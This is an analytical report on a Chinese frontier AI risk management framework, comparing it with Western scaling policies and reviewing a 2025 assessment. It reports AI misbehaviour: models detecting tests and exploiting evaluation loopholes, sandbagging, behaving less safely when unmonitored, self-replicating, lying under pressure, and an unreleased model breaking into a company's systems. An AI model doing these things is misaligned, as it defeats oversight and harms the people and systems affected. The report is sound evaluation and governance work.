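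Bayesian methods help a developer revise a probability when new evidence arrives, such as a red team's failure to defeat a safeguard. Suppose the developer thinks there's a 50% chance that some method of getting round Larch's filters works almost every time. A red team searches for two weeks and finds nothing. If such a method existed, the team would have a 40% chance of missing it. The probability that one exists therefore falls to (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1), or about 29%. The same result from a weaker red team, with a 90% chance of missing the method, would lower the probability only to 47%.

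A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is one reason the Laboratory tests for deliberately poor performance. If Larch deliberately did poorly on the network test, its 5% would be too low, and more attempts of the same kind would not correct it.

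### The green, yellow and red zones

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. Chen and colleagues describe the zones as they applied them under Framework 1.0, and Tse and colleagues similarly outline the general approach.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Releases the model with standard measures and keeps monitoring it |
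| Yellow | Tolerable with safeguards | Strengthens the safeguards, obtains authorisation and controls the deployment |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or restricts development, deployment or both |

The two accounts of the red zone differ slightly. Chen and colleagues refer to suspending development, deployment or both. Tse and colleagues refer to extraordinary measures "such as development and deployment restrictions", which could allow work to continue in a secure facility. The difference would matter to a company that had spent heavily on training a model and wanted to study it or make it safer.

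Larch seems to have crossed the yellow line. On the capture-the-flag tasks, it solved several problems of a kind that moderately skilled people had failed to solve, so it could plausibly get an attacker past an obstacle. Whether it has crossed the red line is harder to decide. One member of the developer's review board argues that Larch is well short of it, because the red line concerns well-defended infrastructure and the test network had no security staff. Another points out that the testers gave Larch simple instructions and only a few hours for each attempt, while a criminal group could spend weeks refining the instructions and give it more time. They disagree about how well the test represents a real attack, and the test scores can't settle that.

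A numerical limit would have helped only partly. Suppose the developer had promised to treat Larch as red if it completed 10% of the simulated attacks. The measured rate of 5% is under that limit, but the confidence interval reaches 17%. The board would still have to decide whether to act on the best estimate or the top of the range, and it would be better to make that choice before seeing the results.

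The board places Larch in the yellow zone. Tse and colleagues recommend reducing risk repeatedly until it is acceptable, so a developer may go through evaluation and mitigation several times. Better filters might bring Larch's remaining risk down to an acceptable level, but rating it green would be a mistake if the developer then concluded that standard measures were enough and removed the filters. It would be simpler to keep Larch yellow for as long as its acceptable risk depends on additional safeguards.

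### Which parts have numbers?

The procedure uses numbers mainly in testing, where a developer can count the tasks a model solves or the requests it refuses. AI45Lab lists severity and likelihood scales and quantitative measures among the Framework's main features, but the definitions of the lines and zones use words such as "unacceptable" and "tolerable" instead of figures. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by judging all the dimensions together rather than having a separate test for each.

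This accurately describes what experts can do at present, but it leaves the same gap as the 45-degree line. Nobody has a common scale for combining an environment, a threat and a capability and comparing the total with a society's resilience, so two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Tse and colleagues recognise that this is a problem for the field and cite a United Nations scientific panel's urgent call for shared, standardised thresholds.

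*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* sets out a stricter method, based partly on practice in high-risk industries. A developer first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Larch's developer might accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of a cyberattack that causes a billion dollars of damage. The developer then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards. For example, if Larch completes 5% or more of the simulated attacks, the filters must stop at least 98% of harmful requests. Finally, the developer uses a risk model to show that filters meeting the 98% standard keep the risk within the limit when Larch reaches the 5% threshold.

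This method lets outsiders check whether the developer kept its word. A company that wants to launch on time will find it easier to reinterpret "substantial help" than to explain away a filter that stopped 91% of requests when its own policy required 98%. The last step is the weak point, because the risk model depends on guesses such as the 200 attempts a year. Most developers who publish safety policies haven't solved this problem either, and the review found that they often use subjective thresholds without measurable conditions.

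Numerical thresholds are probably most useful at the yellow line, where a false alarm is tolerable because it only means some extra work for the developer. A fixed test score that automatically triggers stronger safeguards there doesn't need to be exactly right. The red line has to cover dangers that nobody has tested for, so it requires judgement, and preferably the developer should have to show that the model hasn't crossed it.

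### Risk mitigation

The safeguards come next. For models in the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues report that Framework 2.0 relies on three:

- *User identity checks*, often called "know your customer", as in banking. A customer might have to prove who they are and why they need Larch's advanced hacking functions.
- *Restrictions on input and output*. A filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user.
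- *Deployment oversight*, which means keeping track of where customers use the model and how. The developer could see, for instance, that one account had directed Larch at forty different companies in a week.

All three work only if the developer controls the connection between the user and the model. They don't work for open-weight models, and they stop working if someone steals the weights, so a developer also has to protect the weights with measures such as encryption and strict limits on staff access.

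The invented event tree shows how much each safeguard might contribute. In the second column, identity checks discourage most criminals and better filters catch more of the remaining attempts. In the third column, a criminal group has stolen the weights and shares them with others.

| | Planned release | Stronger safeguards | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 200 | 40 | 200 |
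| Share that filters miss | 10% | 2% | 100% |
| Share of attacks Larch completes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share that defenders fail to stop | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.5 | 0.02 | 5 |

On these figures, the stronger safeguards reduce the risk from one successful attack every two years to one every fifty. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because multiplying the numbers treats the two safeguards as independent. Identity checks mainly discourage amateurs, and people who get past them with false documents are likely to be better than average at fooling a filter too.

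The figures in the last column are a strong reason to spend on weight security. One theft would make the risk 250 times as high as it is with the stronger safeguards, even before the thieves retrained Larch to be better at attacks.

These safeguards protect mainly against misuse. They protect less against loss of control, because a model may undermine its operators' control even while working for a customer whose identity is fully verified. Output filters and deployment oversight could catch some of this behaviour, but only if the developer monitors the model's actions as well as the customer's requests. For an agent like Larch, that means recording the commands it runs and having a reliable way to stop it.

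### Risk governance

In the last stage, the developer assigns responsibility for making and checking these decisions. Tse and colleagues write that internal governance in Framework 2.0 centres on the developer's risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. They don't mention any outside body with the power to block a release, so the authorisation a yellow-zone model needs presumably comes from within the company.

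That arrangement depends heavily on people who may own shares in the company or report to someone who does. In Larch's case, colleagues who knew that the sales team had already announced the launch outvoted the board member who wanted a red classification. A company can reduce this pressure by giving its safety committee a veto and having outside testers repeat the most important experiments. Without such measures, a developer could follow all six stages and still reach the answer it wanted, especially when the thresholds depend on judgement.

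Disclosure is another check, since outsiders can object to a judgement only if they know about it. Tse and colleagues recommend that the document a developer publishes with a model state whether the model uses extended internal reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering), whether the developer monitors all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. They are concerned that a model could form a harmful plan in its reasoning while giving answers that look harmless. A useful document for Larch would also include both network test results, the length of each attempt and the reason for the yellow classification. The developer could leave out the details of successful attacks to avoid helping criminals.

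A release decision also has to expire eventually. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model whenever its training data, later training, architecture, tools, agent abilities, or method of release changes materially. They also recommend reviewing the threshold periodically, because small increases in risk can add up over several releases that each looked acceptable.

Three months after the launch, Larch's developer gives it a memory that lasts between sessions, so that it can continue a task for weeks. Because this changes Larch's agent abilities, the developer repeats the network test. Larch now takes over the network in 9 of 40 attempts, or 23%, and two of those succeed against a security team that knew an attack was coming. The developer can no longer play down the risk by pointing out that the earlier test involved no defenders. Because the developer still holds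 the weights, the board can switch off the new memory that afternoon, restrict Larch to customers it has already checked, or withdraw the model while it decides whether two successes against a real security team amount to crossing the red line.

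## How closely does the Framework follow Western scaling policies?

The Framework closely follows the central idea of Western frontier safety policies, which is that a developer decides in advance which findings will oblige it to add safeguards or stop. It follows them only loosely on how to reach such a decision, using a six-stage procedure that looks more like the ordinary risk management engineers used long before language models existed.

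The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) names three founding documents from late 2023: the first policies from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a primer by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with a policy of this kind. "Western" is a loose name for the group, because it includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

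### The versions now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has reached version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by Anthropic's own commitments, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap (its plans for better protections) and in Risk Reports on its models.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, is older than the Shanghai Framework. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The policy sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three "tracked categories" of capability. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open up new ones.

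Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. This version raised the security standard for misuse risks, to guard against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that change but calls the new section on governance thin.

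Meta tested its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, under an updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's announcement of the model only outlines this policy as a set of threat models, evaluation protocols and deployment thresholds, so the table covers the other three companies.

| Element | Framework 2.0 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
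| Risk domains | Cyber offence; biology; chemistry; persuasion; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber; manipulation; misalignment and AI research |
| Form of threshold | Red lines for outcomes, yellow lines for warnings | Descriptions of capabilities | High and Critical capability | Critical Capability Levels |
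| When developers test | Before development, before release and afterwards | For each Risk Report | During development and before release | Throughout a model's life |
| Required safeguards | In the yellow zone: identity checks, limits on input and output, oversight of use | Anthropic's own roadmap; a stricter list for the industry | At High, before release; at Critical, during development too | Security and deployment measures that depend on the level |
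| Conditions for stopping | Red zone: suspend or restrict development, release or both | Depend partly on Anthropic's lead over competitors | At Critical, halt development until suitable safeguards exist | Release waits until Google accepts the safeguards |
| Who decides | The developer's risk committee or review board | Anthropic's leaders, including a Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders, on advice from a Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
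| Outside review | No outside body with a veto | External review of Risk Reports, with rules on access | At OpenAI's discretion | Where "required or appropriate" |
| Disclosure | The Laboratory publishes tests of other developers' models | Risk Reports, with redactions | Findings published with major models | Safety reports on major models |

In every column, the developer that wants to release the model also judges whether it is safe enough. Anthropic has gone furthest towards changing this, with rules on how it selects outside reviewers, what they can see and what their reviews must contain. The Framework and OpenAI's policy have the firmest wording on stopping, but the Framework is weaker than Anthropic's policy on outside scrutiny.

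The Framework also shares some weaknesses with the Western policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the companies on risk management, and every one scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. For loss of control, they tended to list research ideas instead of working safeguards. The Framework would probably do badly on risk tolerance, because its red lines contain no figures, and on loss of control, because its safeguards are aimed mainly at misuse. It might do a little better on unidentified risks, because threat modelling can reveal dangers that aren't on any list.

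### What comes from the scaling policies

Yang and colleagues acknowledged the influence of Western policies in December 2024, when they presented their yellow line as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy at the time defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

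A promise like that depends on early warning, because a developer who finds a dangerous capability only after training has already built the model. Anthropic's first policy therefore left a margin between the test result that would trigger action and the capability that worried the company. Google DeepMind's first version, from May 2024, used "early warning evaluations" to identify a model before it reached a critical level. The yellow line serves the same purpose, so the idea was not new by the end of that year. The Laboratory and Concordia AI gave the line more weight by making the area beyond it a separate class with its own release rules.

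Meta's policy of February 2025 comes closest to the Framework's three zones. Meta sorted its models into moderate, high and critical risk. It would release a moderate-risk model with suitable protections, keep a high-risk one inside the company, and stop developing a critical-risk one. The Framework is more lenient at the middle level, because a developer may release a yellow-zone model under controls, whereas Meta committed to reducing a high-risk model's risk to moderate before releasing it. Framework 1.0 came out five months after Meta's policy, so the zones could have been borrowed from it, but three-step scales are common enough that the two could easily have arisen separately.

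The link between a test result and a duty to act is the most important thing the documents have in common, and the best evidence that the Framework borrowed from Western policies. General risk management standards don't contain this link in the same form. They tell an organisation to decide for itself what risk it will accept. The Frontier Model Forum points out another difference, which is that AI developers have to prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. A factory owner usually knows which chemicals are in the tanks, but a developer about to train a model much larger than its last one has to plan for abilities that may or may not appear, and tripwires suit that situation well.

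### What comes from ordinary risk management

Three of the Framework's stage names, identification, analysis and evaluation, come from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which uses them in the same order for risk assessment. The Framework adds thresholds after identification and has mitigation where ISO 31000 has treatment. ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 standard, applies the ISO process to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI instead built their policies by starting from particular dangerous capabilities and attaching safeguards to each.

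Several smaller details also have precedents outside AI:

- Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian methods, which the Framework recommends for risk analysis, all appear in IEC 31010, the catalogue of techniques that accompanies ISO 31000.
- "Threat source", the T in E-T-C analysis, is an established term in computer security. A 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies it to accidents as well as attackers, much as the Framework does.
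- The three zones resemble a scheme that Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s. It sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and requires operators to keep reducing a tolerable risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The British scheme arguably matches the yellow zone better than Meta's policy does. Both the scheme and the Framework allow an operator to go ahead with a risk in the middle band as long as it keeps working to reduce that risk.

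None of this proves that the Laboratory's staff worked from these particular documents. Risk managers worldwide use the same vocabulary, and China has adopted ISO 31000 as a national standard, so the staff could have learned the terms without consulting foreign documents. Calling this part of the Framework Western would therefore be misleading.

A more specific comparison is with *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which SaferAI, a French non-profit, published in February 2025. The paper argued that AI companies' policies lacked the rigour of other high-risk industries, and proposed a way to combine those policies with the industries' risk management practices. Its framework has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The paper's main title is almost identical to that of the document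 the Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July.

The table shows how the parts line up.

| ISO 31000 | SaferAI, February 2025 | The Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, set at the start | Thresholds, within analysis and evaluation | Thresholds, as the second stage |
| Identification | Identification | Identification |
| Analysis, then evaluation | Analysis and evaluation together | Analysis, then evaluation |
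| Treatment | Treatment | Mitigation |
| Leadership and oversight, outside the process itself | Governance | Governance |

The Framework separates analysis from evaluation, as ISO 31000 does, and treats governance as a component alongside the others, as SaferAI does. The shared treatment of governance is weak evidence that SaferAI influenced the Framework, because two groups applying ISO's process to frontier AI would both have to add something about who is responsible.

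SaferAI's most demanding idea is missing from the Framework, or at least much weaker there. Campos and colleagues want a developer to state a limit on risk and derive from it measurable thresholds for both the danger and the safeguards. If the Framework did draw on SaferAI's paper, it kept the outline but left out or weakened the part that would have made a developer's decisions easiest to check.

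By late 2025, many others were trying to combine the two traditions. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) systematically compared companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards and looked for ways each could strengthen the other. More than twenty researchers contributed, some of them from SaferAI. The following February, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) set out what remained to be solved. The Laboratory and Concordia AI were therefore early, but European researchers had taken up the same problem at about the same time.

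### Outcomes as well as capabilities

The Framework's red lines are outcomes, whereas Google's critical levels describe what a model can do. Other developers had already used outcomes. Meta built its 2025 policy around them. It listed catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as an automated attack that breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, and then asked what a model would contribute. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, records Meta's test for the top, critical class as whether a model could "uniquely enable" at least one complete catastrophic scenario. The word "uniquely" makes the test hard to meet, because Meta's model might escape the critical class if a criminal could do the same damage with a rival's model. OpenAI's policy also includes an outcome, defining severe harm as the death or grave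 injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

So the Framework's use of outcomes distinguishes it from Google's and Anthropic's policies more than from Western policies in general. OpenAI's definition is also more precise than the Framework's "unacceptable", although it doesn't specify how likely such a disaster has to be before the company acts.

A precise numerical threshold can still be a poor one, as in a policy from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the version the Future of Life Institute examined, xAI's model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, so a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. Anyone can check whether xAI met that limit, but meeting it is little evidence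 that people could keep the model under control. The Framework's red line for loss of control, which is stated in words, is harder to check but much closer to what people are worried about.

### Persuasion

The Framework covers large-scale persuasion and manipulation, as did the first version of OpenAI's policy, in 2023, which included persuasion as one of its main risk categories. That policy's Critical level for persuasion described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

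OpenAI removed its persuasion category in April 2025, three months before Framework 1.0 came out. It said persuasion didn't meet its criteria, which require, among other things, that a risk be severe and either sudden or irreversible. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society would have to handle many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

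Google then did the opposite, adding a critical level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its policy in September 2025. *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, published by iTnews, reports that this level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The Laboratory and Concordia AI had included persuasion two months earlier, so they weren't copying Google, and they were going against OpenAI's most recent decision.

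The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may explain the overlap better than any company's policy. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The final version followed several public drafts and appeared on 10 July 2025, about two weeks before Framework 1.0. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Framework's red-line domains are nearly the same, except that they separate chemistry from biology and omit radiological and nuclear weapons.

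In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the *Preparedness Framework*. Its chapter on risk starts with identification and analysis, then covers how to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and ends with tiers and mitigations. This document, written for regulators, resembles the Chinese Framework more closely than the *Preparedness Framework* does.

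### An adaptation or a synthesis?

The Framework can be read either as a Western scaling policy rewritten for Chinese developers or as a combination of several international sources, including the scaling policies. The yellow lines support the first reading, as do the zones, insofar as they tie test results to rules about release. The stage names and methods of analysis fit the second better, as do the red lines, which overlap heavily with those that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Laboratory's work as building on global best practices, which is compatible with both readings.

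The working core of the Framework owes more to the scaling policies than its table of contents suggests. A developer could set thresholds, test models and hold some back without ISO's process, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for years with policies organised around capabilities. ISO's process alone would give the developer an orderly way to think about risk, but no obvious reason to connect a particular test result to a particular restriction on release.

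"Synthesis" describes the whole document more accurately, though. An adaptation of Anthropic's policy would not need accidents and systemic risks in its taxonomy, or an analysis of the deployment environment, and it probably wouldn't include persuasion. The label also matters politically, because Chinese companies and officials may be more willing to accept a procedure rooted in ISO standards and in an agreement that Chinese scientists helped write than one that an American competitor designed for itself.

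The Framework differs from the scaling policies more in its intended readers than in its contents. The Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it for any developer of general-purpose models, and Campos and colleagues wrote for the same readers. METR (2025) has also published a sample policy for an imaginary developer, which any company may copy and which is based mainly on the EU Code. Documents like these can't specify which executive will sign off a release or when the next round of tests will take place. Some of the Framework's vagueness is therefore unavoidable, and a company that adopted it would have to fill in the details.

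### Who has to stop?

The Framework can also be strict more easily because it addresses all AI developers. Neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI has to give up a product when another company's model reaches the red zone, whereas Anthropic put its own business at risk when it made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But it already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 and dropped the unilateral pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

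Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace. The argument is serious, but it depends on facts that Anthropic is badly placed to judge fairly, since a developer in a close race has a strong incentive to believe that its rivals are more reckless than it is.

The argument has much less force against a rule that everyone follows. If all leading developers stopped at the same red line, none would lose ground to the others. The Framework can reasonably claim that advantage as a general standard, but the advantage exists only once most developers have adopted the standard. A single company that followed the red-zone rule today would face the problem Anthropic described. Anthropic's solution has brought its policy closer to the Framework in form. The strict requirements are now mainly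 recommendations to the industry, and the company's own commitments are looser.

OpenAI, however, paused some of its work in 2026 even though it had strong competitors. On 7 August, the company disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By mid-August, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many research projects connected with Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that teams could not proceed until then, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety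 rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites the company's decisions to pause internal training and withhold a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as examples of how it now sets its pace. Each stage of a model's development requires a safety review. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

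These pauses show that companies can stop despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that written rules cause them to stop. OpenAI's policy called for a halt at the Critical level, but the company had also just suffered an embarrassing breach and was rewriting the policy at the time. It chose which work to pause and when to resume. Its response would probably have satisfied the Framework's red-zone rule too, since "restrict" can cover a two-week pause in part of a training programme.

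Under the EU Code, a regulator oversees such a rule. A company that signs the Code may continue developing or selling a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, which can mean restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. It must give the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model covered, and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, while Meta refused. Anthropic must therefore still apply the acceptability test in Europe, even though it retreated from its own pledge. It makes the first judgement about its own models, but the AI Office can demand the evidence and disagree.

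## What did the first assessment, in July 2025, test and conclude?

The Laboratory's first risk analysis report found no model in the red zone. It put every model in the green zone for cyber offence and for uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and for deception, most models were green and some reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the Laboratory couldn't rule out that most models belonged in yellow. The report gave no zone for the seventh area, collusion between AI agents.

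The detailed results only partly match this summary, which Chen and colleagues give at the start. Measured against the Laboratory's own lines, the scores for dangerous biology and chemistry are worse than the summary suggests, the results for persuading people are better, and one model crossed the yellow line in a test of uncontrolled AI research.

### The models and the scoring

The Laboratory chose from the models available before testing ended on 10 July 2025.

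| Developers | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | DeepSeek-V3 and R1; Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7B, 32B, 72B), QwQ-32B and Qwen3 (8B, 32B) | None |
| Western | Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) and Llama 3.3 70B; Mistral Small 3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4; Gemini 2.5 Flash; GPT-4o and o4-mini |

All eight Chinese models were open-weight and all five closed models were American, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between those two groups comes from openness or from the developers' safety training. The assessment left out some of the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4. The Laboratory tested some models with extended reasoning both on and off, but tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with it off.

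Most tests produce a safety score between 0 and 1, where higher is safer. Often the score is 1 minus the model's success rate at dangerous tasks, so a model that solves 25% of the hacking tasks scores 0.75. A model crosses the yellow line by scoring below a set value. The table restates the lines in plainer units where possible. The figures for protocol faults and dangerous knowledge come from applying the Laboratory's formulas to its published results.

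| Test | Yellow line | Most worrying result | Models over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | More than 40% solved | DeepSeek-R1, 25% | None |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | Score above 50% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41.7% | None |
| Finding faults in biology protocols | Average accuracy above 58.7% | o4-mini, 55.0% | None |
| Dangerous biology: knowledge and refusals | Safety score below 55% | Qwen3-32B, 21% | 16 of 18 |
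| Dangerous chemistry: knowledge and refusals | Safety score below 51.3% | QwQ-32B, 33% | 17 of 18 |
| Persuading people | Success above 60% | Claude Sonnet 4, 63.1% | 1 of 9 |
| Reversing another model's opinion | Success above 60% | Claude Sonnet 4, 93.7% | 8 of 10 |
| Honesty under pressure | Honesty below 40% | DeepSeek-V3, 45.2% | None |
| Safety when supposedly unmonitored | Drop of more than 20 points | DeepSeek-R1, 22 points | 1 |
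| Self-replication | Safety score below 0.4 | Qwen2.5-72B, excess copies in every trial | Several Qwen models |

### Cyber offence

In the capture-the-flag test, the models attempted 40 professional-level tasks from the CyBench benchmark. They had one run at each task, with up to 30 messages and three chances to submit the flag. DeepSeek-R1 solved ten tasks, while o4-mini and the two Claude models solved nine each. Almost every solved task had taken the fastest human team in the original competition 11 minutes or less. Qwen3-32B solved seven tasks with extended reasoning but only two without it.

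The second test, PACEBench, has 15 attack scenarios. Nine involve a single known flaw, three involve several machines, one is a chain of dependent attacks, and two include a firewall. The models had up to five attempts at each. No model completed the chain or got past the properly configured firewall. Every closed model scored higher than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 13.3%.

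The yellow line for PACEBench seems too lenient. The single flaws carry 30% of the marks and the scenarios with several machines carry 20%, so a model that succeeded at all twelve of these challenges would score 50% and still not cross the line, even though it would be very useful to criminals. Chen and colleagues evidently had doubts too, because after calling the risk manageable they add that they can't rule out that frontier models have crossed the yellow lines for cyber offence. The summary omits this caveat.

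### Biological and chemical risks

One test measured whether models could find faults in laboratory protocols. On BioLP-Bench, where the task is to spot a planted error, human experts score 38.4%, while o4-mini scored 45.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6%. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test, experts score 79.0% and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 76.9%. No model reached the yellow line, which is the experts' average over the two benchmarks, but the Laboratory thinks some might have if the testers had put in more effort.

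The tests of dangerous knowledge show most clearly how the Laboratory turned scores into a risk zone. For biology, it averaged two error rates and two refusal rates. A higher error rate counted as safer because a model that knows less is less dangerous.

| | Value used for the yellow line | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about hazardous biology | 39.5% | 12.3% | 17.0% |
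| Wrong predictions of whether a protein is toxic | 20% | 9.0% | 27.8% |
| Refusals of openly harmful questions | 80% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Refusals of more sophisticated harmful requests | 80% | 74.8% | 87.7% |
| Average (the safety score) | 54.9% | 49.0% | 56.5% |

o4-mini is therefore over the yellow line and Claude Sonnet 4 is not. The 39.5% comes from two human specialists, who got 60.5% of the questions right. The Laboratory chose the other three values itself and calls the toxicity one preliminary.

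This average penalizes capable models even if they refuse every harmful request. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every harmful request would score 0, 0, 100 and 100, an average of 50%, which is rated yellow. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model besides Claude Sonnet 4 on the safe side of the line, partly because it did poorly on the knowledge questions. It is defensible to treat knowledge as dangerous even in a model that refuses harmful requests, but then refusals shouldn't make up half of the score.

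Models refused harmful chemistry questions much less often. On one set, half the models refused fewer than 10%, and Qwen2.5-72B refused 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4.2% of that set but 75.4% of another, so the first set may contain many questions that don't look harmful to a model.

The proposed lines put nearly every model in the yellow zone for dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues say only that they can't rule this out, and want detailed threat modelling before saying more. Their caution is reasonable because every model, even Qwen2.5-7B, beat the human specialists on the hazardous biology questions, so those questions no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Earlier studies also found that models with good scores on the same benchmark gave people no significant help beyond what they could find on the internet. The protocol test is probably a better guide to real danger,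 and the models came close to the line on that test but didn't cross it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

For the largest experiment in the report, the Laboratory recruited 8,913 people. Each person discussed with a model three topics, such as banning disposable plastics or letting insurers see genetic test results. They rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. The model posed as a helpful assistant but had instructions to move them towards the opposite view.

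In the human experiment, only Claude Sonnet 4 passed the 60% line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (58.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 (57.4%) came close, and Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest rate, 41.1%. Most models are rated yellow because of tests in which they tried to persuade another model, o4-mini, although the summary attributes the rating to their "effective influence on humans". In those tests, most models passed 60% both on the topics used in the human experiment and on how to vote on public policies.

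Chen and colleagues found that models are easier to persuade than people (average success rates were 76% and 51%), and they warn against using models as direct stand-ins for humans. If the concern is mass manipulation of the public, the models should be rated on the human results, which place one in yellow and eight in green.

Even the human results are hard to interpret, because the experiment had no control group and some people would have changed their rating after any long conversation about the topic. The share of people who moved away from the view the model was promoting gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It was about 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 28% for Qwen2.5-72B. Subtracting these figures from the success rates leaves a net effect of 48 points for Claude and 13 for Qwen, a much larger gap than the one between the success rates themselves. The experiment also doesn't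 distinguish fair arguments that change someone's mind from manipulative ones.

### Deception, uncontrolled AI research and collusion

The honesty test uses the MASK benchmark. A model first answers a neutrally worded factual question, then answers it again after a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. The honesty score is the share of clear answers that stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 93.5%, far ahead of the rest. The yellow line is at 40%, so a model could contradict its earlier answer 59% of the time and stay in the green zone. This threshold is even more lenient than xAI's limit on the same benchmark.

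The other deception test covers sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance. The Laboratory gave each model 200 general-knowledge questions and told it to aim for particular scores between 0% and 100%. Counting only targets below each model's normal score, DeepSeek-V3 missed by about 11 points on average and QwQ-32B by about 56. The test measures how well a model can underperform on request, but it gives little evidence of whether a model would do so unprompted to escape restrictions, which is the real worry.

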